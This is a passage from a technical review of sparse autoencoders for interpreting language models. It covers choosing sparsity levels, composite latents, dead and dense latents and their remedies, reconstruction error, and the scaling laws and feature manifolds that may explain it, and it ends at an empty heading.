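Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the Llama model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, where k-sparse probes also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most of the open SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100. If they are right, many published results used SAEs whose latents mix correlated features.

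They recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low, and as one signal among several. It is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to probe. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

The agreement with probing is good evidence that very sparse SAEs lose useful information, but weaker evidence that 200 is the true L0. The measure assumes that true features point in nearly unrelated directions. If similar features have similar directions in a language model, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the dictionary with the lowest average similarity may not be the correct one.

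There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed to fire too readily and others not readily enough. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs also ended up close to the true L0 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

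### Latents for combinations

Composite latents come from the reward for sparsity. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) considers a dictionary with three latents and three features, where features 1 and 2 are common and feature 3 is rare. The SAE could learn all three features, or it could leave out feature 3 and learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together.

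Suppose the features are perpendicular with strength 1, feature 3 occurs only by itself, and the L1 weight is 0.2. After accounting for shrinkage, the composite latent in the second dictionary lowers the loss by about 0.107 each time features 1 and 2 occur together, while leaving out feature 3 raises it by 0.81 each time feature 3 occurs. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss if the combination is more than about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. A researcher would then see three latents with plausible meanings and no sign that a feature was missing.

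*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reported the first experimental test. Every input had one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small network stored them in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonal directions, each of which represents a colour–shape pair.

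In the first version of the data, each input's colour and shape always had the same strength. A commenter objected that every activation then lay on a diagonal, so the pairs were the natural description of the data, and the post's lead experimenter agreed. In the second version, the two strengths varied independently and the activations filled the whole square, yet the SAEs learned the pairs even more consistently. The L1 penalty can explain this because it favours lower total activation. If each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the average total activation is 1 for latents along the true axes and 0.94 for latents along the diagonals.

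When 75 percent of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, the SAEs found the true features more often but still not reliably. Separate examples of each feature therefore do not always prevent composites, at least in two dimensions.

A latent can also mix uncorrelated features. In one *Broken Latents* experiment, an SAE had eight latents for four independent features, each present on 20 percent of inputs. It recovered all four features. Of the four spare latents, two died, one duplicated a correct latent, and one represented features 1 and 2 together, which occur together on 4 percent of inputs. When that latent fired, the separate latents for the two features did not. A tied SAE recovered the four features, and all its spare latents died.

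Till proposed penalising cosine similarity between decoder directions, since latents for "red triangle" and "red square" would both include the direction for "red". The penalty did not help in the colour-and-shape experiment. In two dimensions this is unsurprising, because the diagonals are perpendicular to each other, just as the true axes are. A commenter on Till's post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer language model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. That suggests the penalty does little harm to reconstruction, but the commenter did not test whether it removed composites. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs match or beat earlier designs on composition too.

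### What a wider dictionary changes

Adding latents removes hedging in the toy models. When Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE a second latent, it recovered both correlated features exactly, even with the low L1 penalty that had caused hedging before. For hierarchical features, however, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption. A narrow dictionary doesn't always mix features, since Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it can recover the most common ones.

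Widening a dictionary does not fix mixing caused by a low L0, and it can even cause such mixing. With 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. With 50 latents, the best L0 was 11. A researcher who widens a dictionary without raising L0 may therefore end up with an L0 that is too low.

Composites tend to get worse as the dictionary gets wider, because the spare latents can represent more combinations. Till points out that if "red" and "triangle" occur in varying proportions, the SAE may use several latents for different mixtures of the same two features before it represents a rare feature. Under an L1 penalty, a latent for a mixture lowers the loss however wide the dictionary is. A TopK SAE benefits less from learning one once it has a latent for every feature and $k$ is large enough for all the features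 present to fire separately.

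## Why do some latents never fire and others fire almost everywhere?

Several spare latents in the toy experiments died, meaning that they stopped firing altogether, instead of turning into composites. Tree SAEs also ended training with many dead latents. A dictionary with many dead latents has far fewer usable directions than its width suggests. Dense latents, by contrast, fire on a large share of all tokens, often defined as more than 10 percent. Researchers agree that dead latents are a waste, but they disagree about whether dense latents are a fault.

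### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the loss. A latent adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, so when $f_i(x)$ is zero, changing the direction $d_i$ has no effect. Slightly changing the encoder row has no effect either, because the ReLU returns zero whether its input, the latent's pre-activation, is −3 or −2.99. A latent that never fires therefore receives no gradient, and its weights stop changing. The same happens in a TopK SAE to a latent whose pre-activation is positive but never among the $k$ largest.

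No finite sample can prove that a latent is dead, so researchers commonly count a latent as dead if it has not fired in the last few million tokens. A latent for a very rare concept may be counted as dead by chance. Dead latents can also make an SAE design look worse than it is. Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0 on a synthetic benchmark, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) attributes this to dead latents rather than a basic flaw in the design.

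In wide dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that fired on only about one token in ten million, and almost none of these were interpretable. When Neel Nanda replicated the work, more than half of his latents fired very rarely. These rare latents had nearly identical encoder rows, and on one input 95 percent of them fired together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) proposed that the L1 penalty kills such latents before they learn anything useful. On this account, they never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever they fired, the gradient pushed their encoder weights towards zero. The remaining weight was on neurons with a small, steady activation, where it acted like a negative bias and kept the latent from firing.

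### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents during training. At intervals, they looked for latents that had not fired for many steps and reset the encoder rows of those latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. The latents could then learn to improve those reconstructions.

Resampling was not enough for very large SAEs, in which more than half of the latents could still be dead, Anthropic reported in January 2024. Its new method, ghost gradients, gives dead latents a gradient at every step:

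1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, $x - \hat{x}$.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function, which is positive and rising even for negative pre-activations.
3. Scale the output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

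Because the output has a smaller norm than the residual it has to match, the gradient tends to raise the latents' pre-activations, so they start firing again. The method often left no dead latents, but it roughly doubled the training compute.

In February, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients greatly improved results on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. It had also found a bug that applied them to every latent at the start of training, and removing the bug made the training loss worse. By March, after other changes to training, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier fixes. In April, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues dropped both resampling and ghost gradients in *Update on how we train SAEs*, because fewer than 1 percent of their latents were dead at the end of training. But in the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues described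 in May, the share of dead latents rose with width, from about 2 percent at 1 million latents to 35 percent at 4 million and 65 percent at 34 million.

Gao and colleagues used a simpler auxiliary loss, AuxK. It takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations on an input, decodes them into a vector $\hat{e}$ and adds

$$\alpha\,\lVert (x - \hat{x}) - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

to the loss, usually with $\alpha = 1/32$. Dead latents thus learn to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) spells out one detail of such a loss: the residual is a frozen target, so no gradient flows back through it to the live latents. Gao and colleagues also started each encoder row as a copy of its decoder direction. With both measures, 7 percent of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, compared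 with up to 90 percent in tests without them.

AuxK is still in common use, and it works well on many models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and found that the auxiliary loss reduced the share of dead latents from 61 to 83 percent, depending on the layer, to almost none. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, the loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 when 64 could fire at once. Raising the limit to 256 instead, without the loss, left 374 dead.

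A low number of dead latents is not always due to the auxiliary loss. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. The auxiliary loss probably contributed little, because it switches off when no latents are dead and was on at only the last two of those checkpoints.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

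All these methods treat latent death as a problem that arises during training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that in many models most latents are dead before the first training step. They had noticed that identical SAEs ended up with almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead latents fell from over 80 percent in early layers to under 20 percent in later ones.

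In the layers with many dead latents, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant across all inputs. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose encoder row has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry receives +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 receives −10. The other entries typically change the total by only about 1, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

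More generally, let $\mu$ be the average activation and $w_i$ the encoder row of latent $i$. Before training, when the biases are zero, the pre-activation is

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on what the input contains. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the outliers by

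$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry.

The share of dead latents follows from $\gamma$ alone. Encoder rows start as random vectors of length 1. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the shift therefore varies from latent to latent roughly as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. For any one latent, the signal varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Over 100,000 inputs, the largest signal is about $C = 4.26$ of its standard deviations above zero. A latent with a shift below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ will therefore not fire on any of them. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, and the predicted share of dead latents is

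$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

At the middle layer of ESM3, $\gamma$ is about 8, so the formula gives $\Phi(-0.53)$, or 30 percent of latents. At $\gamma = 1$, it gives about one in 100,000. As $\gamma$ grows, the share approaches half, because half of all random directions point away from $\mu$.

The same calculation explains why some latents always fire. Shifts are as likely to be positive as negative, so at $\gamma = 8$ another 30 percent of latents start with a positive shift so large that no input can bring them below zero. Only the remaining 40 percent fire on some inputs and not on others.

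In a TopK SAE, far more latents die. At high $\gamma$, the latents with the largest shifts fill nearly all $k$ places on every input, and the others never fire even when their pre-activations are positive. For 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, the predicted share of dead latents is $\Phi(2.42 - C/\gamma)$, which is 97 percent at $\gamma = 8$.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction, without fitting it to the data, on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents before training was 0.82 for latents with permanently negative pre-activations and 0.89 for those that never reached the top $k$. The ReLU formula predicted too many deaths in some layers, because real signals can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signals reached about 8 standard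 deviations instead of 4.3, which was enough to activate some latents that the formula counts as dead.

Simon and colleagues scaled every token's activation to a common size before measuring $\gamma$, because a few very large activations would otherwise inflate $\sigma$ and hide the outliers. Without this step, the correlation within one vision model was −0.61.

### Why training is slow to revive them

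The SAEs in this study subtract a learned bias vector from each activation before encoding it. Training could in principle fix the problem by itself, because the shift would disappear if the bias reached $\mu$. Simon and colleagues followed this process on synthetic data with a chosen $\gamma$.

Latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top $k$ recovered quickly. The live latents, which had first grown to reconstruct $\mu$, shrank and made room for them. At $\gamma = 20$ this took about 200,000 steps, and it happened even when the researchers froze the bias. Latents whose pre-activations were negative on every input recovered only as the bias moved, and never when it was frozen. At $\gamma = 30$ and above, the bias had covered only 50 to 70 percent of the distance to $\mu$ after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90 percent of all latents were still dead.

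The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, an encoder weight multiplies the input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when the input is large, whereas the bias itself must change by the full length of $\mu$. Second, the live latents learn to reconstruct $\mu$ before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would move the bias towards $\mu$. With every other weight frozen, the bias moved about 99 percent of the way to $\mu$ in 120,000 steps, but in normal training it had moved 87 percent of the way after a million.

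Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute size of $\mu$ as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and began with about 98 percent of latents dead, but the average activation is 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98 percent of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83 percent of ESM3's.

AuxK does little for the slow group because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents before decoding them, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still outputs zero and receives no gradient. AuxK does prevent a second wave of deaths, in which latents' pre-activations become negative while the live latents are shrinking. At a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20, this wave causes many of the lasting deaths, so AuxK helps a great deal. At a $\gamma$ of 30 and above, AuxK no longer prevents the second wave, and most of the latents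 with negative pre-activations were dead from the start anyway.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) encountered the same limitation and replaced the ReLU in the auxiliary loss with a leaky ReLU, which passes a small fraction of each negative value. In a synthetic check, this change gave a gradient to latents that had received none, but the check does not show how many latents recover in a full training run.

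### Centring and whitening

The direct remedy is to initialise the bias at the centre of the activations, so that the shift starts at zero. With this change alone, Simon and colleagues cut the share of latents dead before training from 83 percent to near zero on ESM3, and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3. The benefit lasted through training. At the middle layer of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of an ordinary run and about 25 percent with AuxK, while the share in the centred SAE stayed near zero.

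The revived latents were also useful. The researchers counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them with an F1 above 0.7. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, while an uncentred one of 8,192 covered 73.

Bricken and colleagues had already started the bias at the average activation, and Gao and colleagues had also centred their data, but others left out centring because nobody had explained when it mattered. The choice of centre can matter too. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, a few extreme tokens pull the average far from the typical activation. Subtracting the average raised the share of dead latents from 58 to 92 percent, while subtracting the geometric median, which extreme values barely affect, lowered it to zero.

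Centring was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model. Just 4 of the 4,096 principal components of its activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by variance, hold 99 percent of the variance. Latents that point along these 4 have by far the largest pre-activations and take the top $k$ places on every input. Centring reduced the share of latents dead before training only from 96 to 73 percent, and 58 percent were still dead after training. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance, left no latents dead before training. But it also changes the SAE's training objective, because errors in directions that originally had almost no variance now count as much as errors in the main ones.

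Latents that fire early in training can also die later. With a strong enough L1 penalty, about 80 percent of the latents in one centred ReLU SAE died during training. Outliers may also not be the main cause of dead latents in language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but these models were all fairly small, so it is unclear how many of the dead latents for a model such as Qwen3-8B are caused by an offset.

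### The case against dense latents

An offset can explain latents that fire on nearly every token. The dispute over dense latents also includes those that fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, which clearly respond to something in the input.

Early evidence against high-frequency latents came from an attempt to fix shrinkage. In February 2024, Anthropic tried a penalty that acts like L1 on weak activations but levels off for strong ones, so that it does not shrink them. The resulting SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a large number of high-frequency latents, some of which fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. Raising the penalty did not remove them, and Anthropic set the method aside.

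Dense latents also use up much of the sparsity budget. A hundred latents that each fire on 20 percent of tokens add 20 to the average L0. Without them, an SAE with the same L0 might use 20 other, more specific latents on each token. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith therefore worked in 2025 on removing high-frequency latents from JumpReLU SAEs by changing the loss.

### The case that they are features

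The main defence of dense latents is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan. They studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mostly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether such latents come from the training procedure or from the activations, they trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

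In a similar test, Nanda trained an SAE to avoid the direction that his rarely firing latents shared. A new cluster formed around another direction, as one would expect if training itself produces the cluster. Dense latents, however, did not re-form elsewhere, which is good evidence that something in the part of the residual stream where they first appeared causes them. This does not show that each dense latent corresponds to one feature, since a subspace full of overlapping sparse features could have the same effect.

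Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, whose encoder rows and decoder directions are nearly opposite. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

which is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Latent activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from a middle value. If the quantity is rarely near the middle, one of the two will be active on most tokens. The pairs appeared in GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

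Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents by what they appear to track:

| Kind | What it appears to track | Where and how many |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | The sentence and paragraph kinds mostly before layer 10 |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Middle layers; 11 leading pairs in layers 12 to 17 |
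| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 21 at layer 25, or 20% of the dense latents there |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Typically one pair per layer |

It makes sense for some of these signals to be dense. A model needs to track how far into a sentence each token is, for instance to predict the full stop.

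The evidence that nullspace latents have a function is strongest for one pair. Their directions hardly affect the scores of individual tokens, but they can make the activation vector longer. Gemma divides this vector by its length before computing the scores, so extra length makes all the scores smaller and the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one of these directions, the model became more confident, as measured by a fall in the entropy of its predictions. The effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed. The model therefore appears to use this direction to control its confidence. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect, so being a nullspace latent is not enough to show that a latent has a function.

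The context-binding latents are harder to interpret. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and had a language model judge which side the continuation resembled. Given examples from the same text, the judge labelled only 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear. With examples from other texts, this rose to 53 to 80 percent. These latents may work like a slot that holds whatever topic is current, in which case no fixed description would fit them. Or they may represent something general that nobody has managed to describe.

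### Would a penalty on density help?

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the signal really is dense, the latents may not align with it. If two signals are present on every token, any two different directions in the plane they span can reconstruct both with the same L0, so sparsity doesn't favor the true pair.

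Some dense latents may also be avoidable. Sun and colleagues found a group of them that point along the SAE's decoder bias. These may be reconstructing part of the constant offset that Simon and colleagues describe, and a better starting bias might make them unnecessary. Neither paper tested this on Gemma.

A density penalty would apply to all these cases alike. If a dense latent is a mixture of sparse features, the penalty could help by pushing the SAE to represent them separately. But if the latent tracks position or confidence, the penalty doesn't remove that signal from the activations. The SAE must then either split the signal across many narrower latents, each covering part of its range, or leave it out of the reconstruction.

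## What does the dictionary leave unexplained, and does scaling remove it?

Researchers use the term dark matter for the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$, which is everything an SAE leaves out of its reconstruction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that papers use this name for several quantities, so their figures are not interchangeable. The usual one is the fraction of variance unexplained. The error would matter little if it behaved like harmless noise, and would be temporary if wider dictionaries removed it.

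### Is the error worse than noise?

To test the first possibility, Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared the effect of replacing each activation with its SAE reconstruction to that of replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The test used SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text. The KL divergence from the model's original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

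Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors that build up over a text did not explain it either, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random error, but others did far more. Gurnee took this as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors, in which case a smaller reconstruction error might not make an SAE more faithful to the model.

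Some commenters replied that random errors were too harmless to be a fair baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random error mostly falls in directions that the model hardly uses. If the later layers responded to only 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random error would put about 13 percent of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE's error could lie entirely within them. Another commenter thought the result might even favour SAEs, because if later layers are unaffected by small disturbances spread over many features, an error concentrated on a few true feature directions will do more harm than a random one.

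In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with harder baselines. They moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, which were either real or artificial with the same covariance. At layer 6, moving along the artificial differences did nearly as much damage as the SAE's error. At other layers, the new baselines generally matched the effect of the SAE's error better than the old one did, but how closely varied considerably.

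So the error is probably not unusually harmful for its size, but this is only partly reassuring. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a mixture of features, so an error that does as much damage as such a difference may well contain features that the dictionary lacks.

Two other studies suggest that the dictionary misses something. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's predictions, so each real activation lies on a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents and found no such plateaus around them, even when the latents matched some of the statistics of real ones. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary study from AI Safety Camp, looked at sentences such as "The girls that the assistants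 hate", where Gemma 2 2B has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". Swapping in the error vectors from a sentence with a singular subject pushed the model towards the singular verb, so the errors carried information about the particular sentence.

### How much of the error is predictable?

Features missing from an SAE's dictionary should make part of its error linearly predictable from the activation. If the SAE has no latent for a feature with direction $g$, the error contains $s\,g$ whenever the feature is present with strength $s$. A linear probe can estimate $s$ from the activation, at least approximately, and multiplying that estimate by $g$ predicts this part of the error.

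Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on more than 300 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Linear regression from the activation predicted about half of the error vector. The share ranged from 15 to 72 percent and was lower for SAEs that were wider or had a higher L0, as expected if those SAEs miss fewer features. Shrinkage alone cannot explain this predictability, because the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

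The size of the error was even easier to predict. Engels and colleagues summarise their result as predicting more than 90 percent of the error's norm, although their regressions explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the squared norm. Larger SAEs also had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well.

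Engels and colleagues subtract the linear prediction from the error and call the remainder the nonlinear error. As the dictionary widened at a fixed L0, the linear error in the middle layers of Gemma 2 shrank, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, no practical increase in width will remove the nonlinear error there.

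To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each, taking both from a dictionary where they were equally large. The new SAEs explained 46 percent of the variance in the linear error and 41 percent in the nonlinear error. The latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These gaps support the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they are small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the language model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear error as noise.

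Nonlinear error can arise even when the features are linear. A JumpReLU latent stays at zero while its feature is below a threshold and represents the feature above it, so the error rises with the feature's strength up to the threshold and then drops to zero, which no linear function can match. Engels and colleagues therefore tried a better encoder, keeping the decoder directions and using a greedy search to choose the active latents for each input. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

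Their second attempt used SAEs from earlier parts of the model. Their outputs predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error, depending on the part, and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. A higher L0 did reduce the nonlinear error, so some of that error may come from the limit on how many latents can fire.

### A scaling law with a floor

Gao and colleagues had already found signs of an error that width does not remove. They trained TopK SAEs of many widths $n$ and sparsities $k$ on GPT-4 and fitted the reconstruction error with

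$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

$L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term falls as the dictionary widens. $A(k)$ sets its size, and the exponent $\alpha(k)$ sets how fast it falls. $B(k)$ does not depend on width, so it is the floor that the error approaches. The coefficients that Gao and colleagues published give, for $k = 50$,

$$A = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln 50} \approx 1.68, \qquad \alpha = 0.017 + 0.042\ln 50 \approx 0.18, \qquad B = e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln 50} \approx 0.19.$$

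The law then predicts these errors:

| Width | Part that falls with width | Floor | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.390 |
| 1 million | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.327 |
| 16.8 million | 0.082 | 0.192 | 0.274 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.039 | 0.192 | 0.230 |

At a width of 131,072, the floor accounts for about half of the error. Halving the rest takes a dictionary about 46 times as wide. Raising $k$, the number of active latents, reduces the first term because $\alpha$ grows with $k$, but doubling $k$ lowers the floor by only about 6 percent.

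Wider dictionaries also take much more compute to train. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width, so doubling the width takes about 57 percent more tokens and twice the computation per token. Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

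An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the floor cannot be a limit on every possible dictionary. It is a constant that made the fit much better over the widths Gao and colleagues trained. They had not expected to need one, and suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can learn only extremely slowly. For instance, a term with an exponent of 0.01 would fall by only 7 percent if the dictionary became a thousand times as wide, so it would look like a constant over any practical range.

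### Features that form curves

Another possible cause is feature manifolds, which are features whose values trace out a curve or surface instead of lying along a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the days of the week form a ring in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and that moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly.

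An SAE can represent a ring with four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, but it can lower its L1 penalty, and so its loss, by using more latents that represent nothing new. If $m$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, the largest L1 penalty for exactly reconstructing a point on it is $1/\cos(\pi/m)$. That is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. With many latents, each covers a short arc of the circle, which researchers call tiling.

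Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when tiling would crowd out other features. In their model, an SAE divides its $N$ latents among features so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. If every feature is a single direction, a second latent for it is useless, and the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features.

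Manifolds can change this. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-b}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the number of features with at least one latent still grows in proportion to $N$. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, common features keep attracting latents and the number of features found grows only as

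$$N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to make a dictionary find far fewer features than it has latents. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, because neither exponent is known for a language model. In their toy experiments, SAEs could use more than 10,000 latents on high-dimensional hollow spheres. But when the feature's strength varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. They consider varying strength more realistic, and this result is their best argument that the problem may be mild.

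They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs. Tiling there should produce latents with almost identical directions, but few latents had such a neighbour. In one SAE, they examined the latents that had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and every one of those neighbours was dead.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues studied represented a manifold with many redundant latents that covered overlapping sections. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It falls between using one small group of latents for the whole manifold and giving each latent its own section. In synthetic data with known manifolds, the SAE came closest to a compact group when $k$ was about 4, and did worse with fewer or more active latents. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the latents for a manifold form a sensible group.

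### Does geometry explain the floor?

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at one layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. At each layer they measured how fast the error fell with width and estimated the shape of the activations, including their curvature and their intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which they vary locally.

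The width exponent varied by layer. Five-sixths of the way through each model, it was within about 0.03 of the 0.18 found for GPT-4 at the same relative depth, but it was lower in the middle and final layers, where curvature was high. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted the exponent better than depth alone did. When Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers, these two measures explained 83 percent of the variance in one model and 96 percent in the other.

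In real layers, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic manifolds to separate their effects. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature predicted the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents, better than intrinsic dimension did. SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds with almost no error.

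The evidence for a floor in Gemma is much weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at only six layers, and among these, floors were higher where intrinsic dimension and curvature were higher. The wider Gemma Scope SAEs also had different training budgets, so part of the trend may reflect training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that curvature does not prove a floor exists, because more latents can approximate a curve ever more finely. Zaher and colleagues claim only that this error falls slowly with width over the range anyone can train.

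### How common must a concept be?

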